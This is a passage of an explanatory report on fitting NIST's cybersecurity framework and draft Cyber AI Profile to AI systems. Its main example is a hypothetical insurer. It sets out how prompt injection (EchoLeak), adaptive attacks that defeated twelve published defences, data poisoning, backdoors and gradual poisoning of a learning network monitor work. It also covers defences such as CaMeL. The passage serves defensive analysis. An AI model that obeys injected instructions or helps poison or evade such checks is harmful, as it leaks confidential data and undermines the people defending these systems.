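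David C suggests treating prompt injection as a "confused deputy" problem instead. In this kind of problem, someone who lacks a privilege tricks a program that has it into using it on their behalf. In EchoLeak, the attacker couldn't read the employee's files but got Copilot, which could, to read them. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy by making it check who is making the request. David C considers language models "inherently confusable" because they can't reliably make that check.

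Ravia also compares prompt injection to older software flaws, but is more hopeful. Once programmers had singled out stack overflows, a particular way of writing past the end of a program's memory, they could design a protection that stops most such attacks. Ravia thinks that defining prompt injections more precisely could lead to similarly precise protections, and says that Aim has built one. Aim sells security products, so it has an interest in this being true. David C advises readers to beware of any product that claims to stop prompt injection rather than reduce it.

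### Filters and repeated attempts

A filter that stops nearly every attack sounds good enough. Suppose a filter stops 99% of malicious emails, and each email has the same chance of getting through regardless of what happened to the others. The probability that at least one of *n* emails gets through is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

For 100 emails, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%. A filter that stops 99.9% of them would reduce that to about 10%, but the attacker could get back to 63% by sending 1,000 emails, which costs almost nothing. Repeated attempts don't improve the attacker's chances against a parameterised query.

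The assumption that the attempts are independent is a simplification that can make the estimate too high or too low. If the attacker sends the same email 100 times, a filter that stops the first copy will probably stop them all, and the overall chance of success may be close to 1%. But if the attacker learns from each failure and rewrites the email, each attempt is more likely to succeed than the last. An attacker can also buy a subscription to the same assistant and practise on it, so that the first email the victim receives already works.

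The figure of 99% also depends on which attacks the tester used. Defences for image classifiers that looked strong against old attacks often failed against attacks designed to defeat them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the same is true of language models. The researchers, who came mainly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, examined twelve defences. Some were against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to make a model break its developer's rules. Most of the defences' designers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

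Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker. Three were automated: one followed gradients, one used reinforcement learning to improve its attempts, and one searched through many variations of a text. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people in a public contest. For each defence, the researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work. The table shows how often the automated attacks succeeded.

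| Defence | Approach | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Point out which text to trust, or repeat the user's request | Over 95% |
| RPO | Add an instruction optimised to prevent harmful answers | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers, StruQ | Train the model on known attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Train the model on known attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Use a separate classifier to detect attacks | Over 90% |
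| PIGuard | Use a separate classifier to detect attacks | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Check whether the text disrupts a hidden test task | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Run the model twice and compare its actions | 76%, or 95% for an attacker who knew the design |

On a standard set of old attacks, MetaSecAlign had let through 2%, and Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as little as 1%. A company that bought one of these defenses based on such a test would have expected something like the 99% filter in the example, but it would have had almost no protection against an attacker who adapted.

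The human contestants beat every defence they faced. On a selected group of tests, they collectively succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. This is partly because there were hundreds of contestants, and the contest counted a scenario as broken if any one of them succeeded. A company with a public email address is in a similar position, because many people can attack it and only one has to succeed.

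Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers a great deal of computing power, and in some tests let them see how confident the classifier was, so these results don't measure how often a real criminal would succeed. Nobody outside Microsoft could see how confident Copilot's classifier was. The researchers also tested each defence mostly as its designers had, so the table doesn't rank the defences. Aim's researchers had fewer advantages but still got an email past Microsoft's classifier just by wording it carefully.

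Nasr and colleagues don't recommend abandoning the classifiers, which are easy to install and stop careless attackers. But combining several didn't solve the problem, and making them stricter would block more legitimate messages. The tests also can't show that any defence is safe, because a failed attack may only mean that the attacker wasn't good enough.

### Limiting what a deceived model can do

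If nobody can reliably stop a model from being deceived, a designer can try to make the deception harmless. Security teams have long done this with employees. They know that some will fall for phishing emails, so they give each person access only to what the job requires, a rule known as least privilege. The CSF includes this rule in PR.AA-05, which covers access permissions.

Copilot followed the usual form of this rule. It could use only the data that the employee could already open, as heise's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* points out. But it used the employee's access while acting on a stranger's instructions. David C recommends a stricter rule, from a discussion between Willison and another programmer: when a model reads something, its privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote it. An assistant that reads a stranger's email could then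 do only what the insurer would allow that stranger to do.

Another way to find dangerous designs is to check for what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from outsiders, and a way to send information out. An assistant that reads claimants' emails for the insurer would have all three if it could also look up other customers' files and load web pages. The insurer could remove the web access, or let the assistant see only the file of the customer who sent the email.

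CaMeL, which Debenedetti and others at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, builds such limits into the program that runs the model. It develops Willison's earlier idea of dividing the work between two language models. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how the parts fit together. The first model sees only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. The second model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text, but it can't use tools and can only fill in values the plan needs. An ordinary program, called the interpreter, carries out the plan.

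Suppose an employee at the insurer asks the assistant to find the repair date in a garage's email and send it to the customer. The first model writes a plan with three steps: get the garage's email, extract the date, and send the date to the address in the customer's file. The second model reads the email and extracts the date. If the garage has hidden an instruction in the email to send the customer's whole file to somebody else, the second model may well try to follow it, but it can't send a file or add a step to the plan.

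The email could still cause harm through the values. If the plan took the customer's address from the garage's email instead of the insurer's records, the garage could supply its own address. CaMeL's interpreter therefore attaches a label, called a capability, to every value and checks the labels against a set of rules before each use of a tool. One rule might prohibit the assistant from sending personal information to an address that came from an outsider's email. These rules are ordinary code, so the wording of an email can't override them.

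*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that on AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks and attacks for assistants that use tools, CaMeL was much more secure than Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and a method that restricts which tools the model can use, with a comparatively modest loss of usefulness. Given the results of Nasr and colleagues, outperforming the first two is weak evidence of security. CaMeL's design is a better reason for confidence, because its protection doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack. Some of CaMeL's designers, including Carlini and Tramèr, also helped to break the twelve defences, so they have a reason to prefer their own approach, but their attacks on the others did succeed.

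CaMeL doesn't stop the garage from giving a false date, which the assistant will pass on. Somebody also has to write the rules, and an attacker can exploit a missing one. The design suits tasks that the first model can plan in advance. It is much less suitable if the employee says "do whatever this email asks", because then the untrusted text has to determine the plan. An assistant like Copilot is useful partly because people can give it vague requests like this.

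Researchers are still extending the design. *CaMeLoT* adds formal logic so that a program can check a plan before the plan runs, while CaMeL applies its rules only when the plan is about to use a tool. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* covers systems in which AI agents exchange messages, where one deceived agent might pass the attacker's instructions to another.

Microsoft moved partly in this direction after EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral report that its updates let customers keep outside emails away from Copilot in certain situations. Doing so would make Copilot less useful to the insurer, since many of the emails its staff want help with come from customers and garages. David C accepts that the limits may sometimes be too restrictive, and says that if a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool.

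### Whether AI flaws need their own reporting system

Aim reported EchoLeak to Microsoft and published only after Microsoft had fixed it. Skylight had not done the same with Cylance, because its researchers didn't think of a bias in a model as a vulnerability. EchoLeak suggests that the normal disclosure procedure can work for AI products once people think to use it.

Security specialists, machine learning researchers, lawyers and officials had reached a similar conclusion at a workshop in July 2022. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reports that participants thought existing arrangements, such as CVE numbers, CVSS scores and coordinated disclosure, were probably broad enough for many AI vulnerabilities. They thought AI flaws differed from ordinary ones, but not enough to justify a separate system. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile also treats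 standard disclosure practice as sufficient.

The workshop took place before the term "prompt injection" existed, so EchoLeak is a useful test of its conclusion. Musser and colleagues predicted that developers who couldn't completely remove a vulnerability would leave the system online and try to limit the damage. Companies have done this with assistants that read untrusted text.

The existing system works less well for warning other people. A company that ran Struts could look up the CVE number and learn that it was at risk. The record for EchoLeak lists one product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, with no version number, and Microsoft has already fixed the flaw. Ravia warns that any application that relies on a language model and accepts text from outsiders may be open to similar attacks, but a company that has built its own assistant won't learn this by checking its software against the CVE list.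 Musser and colleagues found in 2023 that organisations had no trusted forum for sharing information about attacks on AI, and several participants said they would benefit from one.

CVSS scores also leave out how often an attack succeeds, which matters when deciding what to fix first. They rate an attack's difficulty only as low or high. An attack on a language model may work once in twenty attempts or nineteen times in twenty, and a small change to the model can move it from one to the other.

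It can also be hard to say what counts as a vulnerability. Musser and colleagues define one as a set of conditions that lets somebody violate a security policy, written or unwritten. EchoLeak clearly qualifies, because confidential data could leave the company. But they point out that wearing sunglasses in front of a face recognition camera also makes the system work less well, and few people would call that an attack. The applicant who hides a sentence in a CV falls somewhere in between. A researcher who discovered that the trick worked might not know whether to report it to the employer, the company that made the recruitment software or the developer of the language model.

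Researchers also face some legal uncertainty. The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, depends largely on whether someone accessed a computer without permission, and many attacks on models don't involve that. Musser and colleagues advised against changing the law for now, and noted that companies can reduce the risk to honest researchers by publishing a policy that invites them to test a product.

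A separate system for AI would not have made any of these difficulties easier to handle. EchoLeak depended on a model that followed injected instructions, a faulty link filter and a gap in a browser policy, so two systems would have had to divide one attack between them. It makes more sense to extend the existing system, for example by adding a success rate beside the severity score and a way to warn the makers of similar products.

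The CVE record for EchoLeak requires no action from the insurer, but the insurer's own claims assistant has the same weakness. Outcome ID.RA-01 covers vulnerabilities in the insurer's assets, so the insurer should add "reads emails from strangers" to its register, along with a list of everything the assistant can access. Unlike the entry for an unpatched server, this one will stay open for as long as the insurer uses the assistant.

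## NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile

Any company that applies the CSF to machine learning has to decide what AI changes for each outcome. NIST has begun this work for everyone in the Cyber AI Profile, a Community Profile that Megas and colleagues published as a preliminary draft in December 2025. For each of the 106 outcomes, NIST had to judge whether ordinary security practice is enough for an AI system, so the draft amounts to NIST's own test of whether the framework transfers.

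### Contents and status

NIST proposed the Profile in a concept paper in February 2025 and held a public workshop that April. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Snyder and Patrick, 2026) reports that participants discussed questions and comments on the paper. Three online working sessions followed in August and September. NIST published the draft on 16 December 2025 and accepted comments until 30 January 2026.

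The Profile isn't finished. On 14 November 2026, the project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed its status as "Reviewing Comments". ("SI" in the new name is the US government's term for AI.) NIST had held three more working sessions in April and May. It isn't clear how many rounds remain, because the draft says an "initial public draft" will come next, while NIST's announcement of the draft mentions "the next and final version". Megas and colleagues warn that significant changes are possible.

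The draft has a table for each of the six Functions, with a row for each outcome. One column is for general advice, though NIST often had none to give, and three more are for the Focus Areas.

- *Secure* is about protecting an organisation's own AI systems, along with their data and suppliers. The insurer's photo model and claims assistant belong here.
- *Defend* is about using AI for security work, such as sorting through thousands of alerts.
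- *Thwart* is about attackers who use AI, for example to write convincing phishing emails or imitate an executive's voice.

Only Secure directly concerns whether the CSF suits machine learning, but the areas overlap. A malware detector like Cylance's comes under Defend when it looks for malware and under Secure when someone tries to fool it, so some useful advice about attacks on models appears in the Defend column.

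NIST also gives each outcome a proposed priority in each Focus Area: 1 for high, 2 for moderate and 3 for "foundational", which it says doesn't mean low. ID.RA-08, which covers handling reports of vulnerabilities, gets a 3 under Secure and a 1 under Thwart, because attackers with AI can exploit a reported flaw faster and on a larger scale.

Megas and colleagues state that the priorities don't reflect how difficult an outcome is to achieve. This makes the priorities less useful for planning. The insurer could turn the gaps in its first Profile into a budget because it knew that more scans and two more staff would close them. The insurer can see from a priority of 1 which outcome to work on first, but there may be no known way to achieve it.

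### Where ordinary practice is enough

Where NIST found nothing specific to AI, it wrote "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which it defines as meaning that an organisation's existing security activities are sufficient for AI systems. The table shows how often the phrase appears in the Secure column. For example, "4 of 10" means that NIST gave ten outcomes that priority and used the phrase for four of them. The count leaves out two Recover outcomes about communication during recovery.

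| Function | Priority 1 | Priority 2 | Priority 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 1 of 6 | 4 of 10 | 13 of 15 | 18 of 31 |
| Identify | 0 of 6 | 3 of 7 | 7 of 8 | 10 of 21 |
| Protect | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 8 of 8 | 9 of 22 |
| Detect | 0 of 2 | 0 of 3 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 11 |
| Respond | 0 of 2 | 1 of 4 | 7 of 7 | 8 of 13 |
| Recover | – | 0 of 2 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 6 |
| Total | 2 of 23 | 8 of 33 | 45 of 48 | 55 of 104 |

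Including the two missing outcomes, the total would be between 55 and 57 of 106. By NIST's assessment, a security team can therefore treat an AI system like any other system for slightly more than half of the framework's outcomes.

The phrase is common at priority 3 and rare at priority 1. This is partly because NIST set the priorities by how much an outcome matters for the challenges of each Focus Area, so an outcome that AI barely affects will usually get a 3. Still, it means that ordinary practice is mostly sufficient where AI makes little difference, and that NIST nearly always saw a need for more where AI matters most.

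The count is only a rough measure. For DE.CM-06, which covers monitoring outside service providers, NIST says the methods stay the same but doesn't use the exact phrase, so the table doesn't count that row. The table also leaves out DE.CM-09, where NIST uses the phrase only for AI activity that a person starts. NIST also calls the choice of advice and priorities "a subjective exercise" based on expertise and observations in the field. Nobody tested whether standard practices had protected AI systems under each of the 55 outcomes.

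The columns are also inconsistent in places. For RS.MI-02, which covers removing the cause of an incident, NIST treats standard practices as enough under Secure but advises dealing with poisoned training data under Defend. For RC.RP-05, which covers checking restored systems, NIST again gives only the standard phrase under Secure but recommends looking for "residual poisoning" in restored models and data under Defend. The insurer's photo model can retain a backdoor just as easily as a malware detection model can, so both pieces of advice belong under Secure too. The total of 55 therefore probably overstates how often NIST would consider ordinary practice enough.

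NIST's draft profile covers AI without adding to the framework's 106 outcomes. This is some evidence that the framework's categories fit AI, but not strong evidence, because a Community Profile starts from the existing outcomes. A stricter test is whether the profile's extra advice leads to controls that work.

### Vulnerabilities and changes

ID.RA-01, the outcome on identifying, validating and recording vulnerabilities, has priority 1 in all three Focus Areas. Under Secure, Megas and colleagues describe adversarial inputs as a new class of vulnerability that organisations need to identify, track and record. The insurer can record that its photo model is open to such inputs, which would be useful because the entry's owner might then arrange for an assessor to check the largest claims.

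Finding the inputs that fool the model is much harder. For this outcome, NIST lists the same SP 800-53 controls as for any other system, copied from its existing table of links between the two publications. They include RA-05, the scanning control, which can't find adversarial inputs, and penetration testing, where experts try to break into a system. Penetration testing is closer to what the insurer needs, but the experts would have to design attacks specific to its model and defences.

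Elsewhere in the draft, Megas and colleagues explain why the outcome is so hard to achieve. AI vulnerabilities tend to be "more difficult to identify, verify, diagnose, and document" than those of other systems, and ID.RA-01 requires roughly these tasks. They add that some vulnerabilities are difficult to mitigate because they are inherent in the model or its training data. The draft describes these problems well but doesn't provide a method for solving them.

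ID.RA-07 covers managing changes and assessing their risks. An administrator who installs a patch can usually read a description of what it alters. But Megas and colleagues warn that even a small change to a model may create risks that are "unknowable ahead of time", and that testing the changed model may be the only way to learn the effects. They advise using version control for the software, settings and training data.

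This advice leads to a partly effective control. The insurer can train the new model on a separate machine, compare its decisions with the old model's on thousands of past claims, and release it only if the differences make sense. But the comparison would miss a backdoor whose trigger doesn't appear in any of those claims.

NIST judges that standard practices are enough for vulnerability disclosure (ID.RA-08). EchoLeak showed that this is mostly right, although the CVE record did little to warn the makers of similar assistants.

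NIST's advice on ID.RA-02, which covers information about threats, could help with those warnings. Megas and colleagues point out that new jailbreaks and prompt injections are more likely to appear first in AI research papers than in the usual security bulletins, and they suggest following sources such as the AI Incident Database. They also mention that the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended setting up an information sharing centre for AI security, which might become the trusted forum that researchers and companies lacked in 2023. The insurer could assign someone to read these sources without waiting for new technology, although reading about an attack doesn't provide a defence against it.

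### Data and suppliers

GV.SC-01 covers the overall programme for managing supply chain risk. Here, NIST advises giving the origin of data as much weight as the origin of software and hardware. It counts all input data, both training data and the data a model receives in use, as part of the supply chain.

This is a sensible way to think about the photo model, but it makes every customer who files a claim one of the insurer's suppliers. The other supply chain outcomes include checking suppliers before signing a contract and monitoring them afterwards. The insurer can do this for the company it rents computers from, but hardly for 100,000 claimants a year. It would need a substitute for them, such as training only on photographs of cars that an assessor has seen in person.

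For ID.AM-07, on data inventories, NIST recommends recording where datasets came from and how engineers transformed them during training. It notes that modified data could be a sign of poisoning. The records are useful after an attack but, like hashes, can't show whether the data was harmless when it arrived. The fraudsters with the blue sticker never modified the insurer's files, so an inventory would have correctly listed each of their photographs as a genuine claim.

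PR.DS-01, which covers the protection of stored data, is one of only two priority 1 outcomes under Secure where NIST considers standard practices enough. Megas and colleagues mention poisoning in this row, but say the remedies are encryption and backups, as for other software. Encryption can stop someone from tampering with photographs on the insurer's server, but it doesn't help with photographs that were already poisoned when customers sent them in, and a backup would preserve those too. They also write that models "will not train well" on tampered data, which is true only of crude poisoning. NIST deals with the data's origin elsewhere, but a security manager who read only this row could easily conclude that encryption and backups are enough to protect against poisoning.

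The most concrete advice on poisoning is in the Defend column of GV.SC-01. Suppose a model monitors a company's network for attacks and keeps learning from each day's data. An attacker works out what triggers an alert and does it repeatedly without causing damage. The model gradually learns to treat this behaviour as a false alarm, so it sends no alert when the attacker uses it in a real attack. NIST suggests turning off continuous learning or checking the data before the model learns from it.

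Turning off continuous learning fully prevents this version of the attack, because the model can no longer learn to ignore anything. However, the company gives up some of the model's ability to adapt. At the insurer, which retrains only every three months, the same measure would give the engineers time to check new photographs, but they would still have to recognise the poisoned ones.

NIST recommends finding out how an outside supplier trained and evaluated its model and what data it used. It also suggests an AI version of a software bill of materials, a list of the components inside a product. Such a list would help the insurer if a dataset turned out to be poisoned, just as an ordinary one would have helped companies find Log4j. However, it would only name the datasets, not show what is wrong with them. A company of the insurer's size may also find that a large AI developer refuses to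 answer detailed questions about its training data.

### Access, inputs and monitoring

NIST's advice on access is easier to put into practice. For PR.AA-05, which covers permissions, Megas and colleagues recommend giving an AI agent only those its role requires. For PR.AA-01, they recommend giving AI systems their own identities and credentials, so that staff can trace what each one did. The insurer's claims assistant could then have its own account with access to one customer's file at a time, instead of the much wider access of the employee who uses it.

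NIST gives similar advice for PR.PS-05, which covers unauthorised software. Some AI agents can write and run code, and NIST says that in most applications organisations should restrict this ability, require approval for it, confine it to an isolated environment or remove it. Security teams already know how to operate these controls, which work even if an attacker fools the model.

In the row for PR.DS-10, which covers data in use, Megas and colleagues note that a conventional database query returns exactly the records a programmer specified. An AI system that searches by meaning returns whatever seems relevant, and its owner has much less control over the results. Megas and colleagues recommend treating a model as just as sensitive as the data it was trained on and the data it can read. This is a good rule for deciding who may use the model. Under it, the insurer wouldn't let an assistant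 that can read every customer's file answer questions from the public. The Defend column adds output filters, which are worth having but didn't stop EchoLeak.

The results for monitoring are more mixed. For ID.AM-03 and DE.CM-01, NIST advises keeping AI systems' network traffic separate from traffic from people or ordinary programs, so that investigators can quickly tell where a problem started. It also suggests monitoring connections to suppliers of models and datasets. An organisation can do this with familiar tools, although NIST admits it is difficult to tell whether outside traffic comes from a person or a bot.

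DE.CM-09 covers monitoring hardware and software, and has priority 1. Some of the advice is practical. A company can log every file an agent opens and every program it runs, and raise an alarm if the assistant that answers claims emails starts changing passwords. But Megas and colleagues also suggest monitoring for adversarial inputs, without mentioning how often detectors for these inputs have failed against adaptive attacks. The insurer might buy a detector, write "inputs monitored" in its Profile and believe it has achieved the outcome.

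Two later outcomes depend on that detector. For DE.AE-02, NIST recommends analysing events such as adversarial inputs, which staff can do only after noticing them. For RS.AN-03, which covers finding the root cause of an incident, NIST says organisations may need new expertise, tools and methods to diagnose such attacks. It gives this outcome priority 1 but doesn't specify which tools or methods would work.

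### Recovery

Megas and colleagues are most candid in the draft's advice on recovery. For PR.IR-03, which covers resilience, they list backups, hardened models, combinations of several models, and automatic switching to a spare. They warn that an older model may share the current one's weakness, and that producing a new model without it may be "non-trivial". This warning is right for adversarial inputs. If the insurer discovered that a certain pattern of pixels fools its October model, going back to the July model would help little, because that model learned from mostly the same photographs in the same way.

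For PR.DS-11, NIST recommends keeping backups of validated models, clean training data and settings. The hard part is establishing that the models are valid and the data is clean, because the insurer has to know which copy predates the poisoning. For RC.RP-03, which covers checking backups, NIST suggests that an organisation may need to change or add to its data to "patch" a vulnerability, but it gives no method for finding the data that needs changing.

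NIST's advice on response plans is more immediately useful. Under ID.IM-04, the draft recommends procedures for reducing a model's access to data, tools and networks, using logs to find the fault, and restoring an earlier version of the model and perhaps of its dataset. An insurer could write these steps down and rehearse them. The draft gives this outcome only priority 3, which is slightly surprising because recovery will be difficult for a company that hasn't kept the earlier versions.

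### What the workshop raised

NIST asked reviewers whether there were significant gaps between organisations' current practices and those that AI requires. It also discussed the draft at a workshop in January 2026. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2026) list the main themes in *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*, which has the same title as the earlier report. The themes included governance, the ways attackers can reach AI systems, the Profile's stability over time, the need for consistent terms, and requests for more specific, risk-based guidance with examples of use.

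The request for consistent terms is well founded. NIST chose not to define AI in the draft so that the document would stay useful as the technology changes. Its examples range from language models to search engines and expert systems. An expert system follows rules that people wrote, so unlike the photo model, it has no training data to poison. A row about "AI systems" may therefore apply fully to one product and barely to another, and the reader has to work out which. The draft had no glossary, although NIST plans to add one.

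The CSF can keep its wording for years because it contains so little about any specific technology. A Profile with specific guidance would help the insurer more, but it would go out of date sooner. NIST could keep the Profile general and put the changing details in a separate publication, as it already does with the CSF and its lists of controls.

### Control overlays and the AI Risk Management Framework

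NIST is developing such a publication, the Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), which adapts controls from SP 800-53 to particular uses of AI. Megas and colleagues list three areas: generative AI, predictive AI, and AI agents working alone or in groups. The photo model would come under predictive AI, and the claims assistant under generative AI, or under agents if it can act without an employee's approval.

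Overlays fill part of a gap that *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) identified. The paper noted that SP 800-53 offers about 1,000 detailed controls in 20 families and that AI had no equivalent. An overlay can specify much more precisely than the Profile how the insurer should restrict an agent's permissions or what it should record about a model. However, an overlay selects and adapts safeguards from a catalogue that NIST wrote mainly for conventional systems. If no reliable detector for poisoned photographs exists, an overlay can't provide one, though it would be a natural place to publish one that researchers had developed.

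The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is another alternative. Its four functions are Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, and it covers the responsible use of AI in general. It would help the insurer with questions outside security, such as whether the photo model treats customers fairly. For cybersecurity risks such as the blue sticker, however, it refers the insurer back to the CSF and to NIST's general Risk Management Framework. NIST was also revising the AI RMF in December 2025 and deferred adding it to the draft's references until a later version.

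### Functional, lifecycle and threat-based approaches

The CSF and the AI RMF both start from the activities an organisation should carry out, which Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy call a functional approach. They compared this approach with two others that security teams use. They were writing about the most advanced AI models and their possible catastrophic risks, but the comparison also works for a photo model.

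| Approach | Starting point | A first step for the insurer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | Activities an organisation needs | Rank the CSF outcomes in a Profile | Hard to set priorities or see which threats it covers |
| Lifecycle | Stages of building and using a system | Check photographs before training starts | Can miss work that cuts across the stages |
| Threat-based | Methods attackers use | List the ways to fool or poison the model | Covers only deliberate attacks |

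Ee and colleagues recommended starting with the functional approach because it was the most developed. To demonstrate it, they used it alongside the lifecycle approach to examine the voluntary safety commitments that leading AI companies made in July 2023. They found gaps in governance, in reviews before a model's release, and in monitoring and incident response afterwards. This kind of analysis works well for finding activities that nobody has promised to do, but it can't show whether the promised activities would stop an attack, and the draft Profile has the same limit.

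The lifecycle approach suits data poisoning better. Dealing with a problem earlier in development, which security teams call "shifting left", makes it easier to fix. Rejecting a suspicious photograph in March is much less work for the insurer than searching for it among 59,000 others in November. But the approach concentrates on what the developer does, so it wouldn't prompt the insurer to think about how fraudsters operate.

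A threat-based approach would lead the insurer to the idea of a trigger in a photograph more quickly than reading "vulnerabilities in assets are identified". The best-known example for AI is ATLAS, a public catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems, which follows the pattern of ATT&CK, an older catalogue of conventional attacks. MITRE, the research organisation that publishes both, also employs most of the people who wrote the draft Profile with NIST. Each ATLAS entry describes a technique and is listed under a tactic, the intermediate goal that the technique helps the attacker achieve. The insurer could go through the techniques and ask which ones a claimant could use.

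In 2023, Ee and colleagues thought that the tactics in ATLAS followed the conventional ones too closely, and suggested adding AI-specific ones, such as compromising the training process. They also wanted a companion catalogue of the ways criminals might use AI against other people, with limited public access so that it wouldn't serve as a manual. Separating attacks on AI from attacks that use it resembles NIST's later division between Secure and Thwart. ATLAS also lists countermeasures, which NIST cites throughout the draft, though even a well-understood technique may not have one that stops it. One countermeasure is logging AI systems' activity, which is useful for the same reasons as the logging NIST recommends.

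The three approaches are complementary, and Ee and colleagues recommend using them all for defence in depth. They illustrate the principle with an accident in January 1961, when a US bomber broke up over North Carolina and released two nuclear bombs. One began its detonation process. The accident had disabled three of its four safety mechanisms, and only the fourth, a low-voltage switch, prevented an explosion.

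The accident is a good argument for having a fourth mechanism, but it also shows that one event can disable several at once. Frameworks can have a similar problem. The insurer might find "monitor for adversarial inputs" in its Profile, include the same check in its development process, and choose it again after reading about an attack in ATLAS. If all three entries rely on the same detector, an attacker who evades it defeats all three. An assessor who inspects the car in person would be a separate layer, because the photograph cannot change what the assessor sees.
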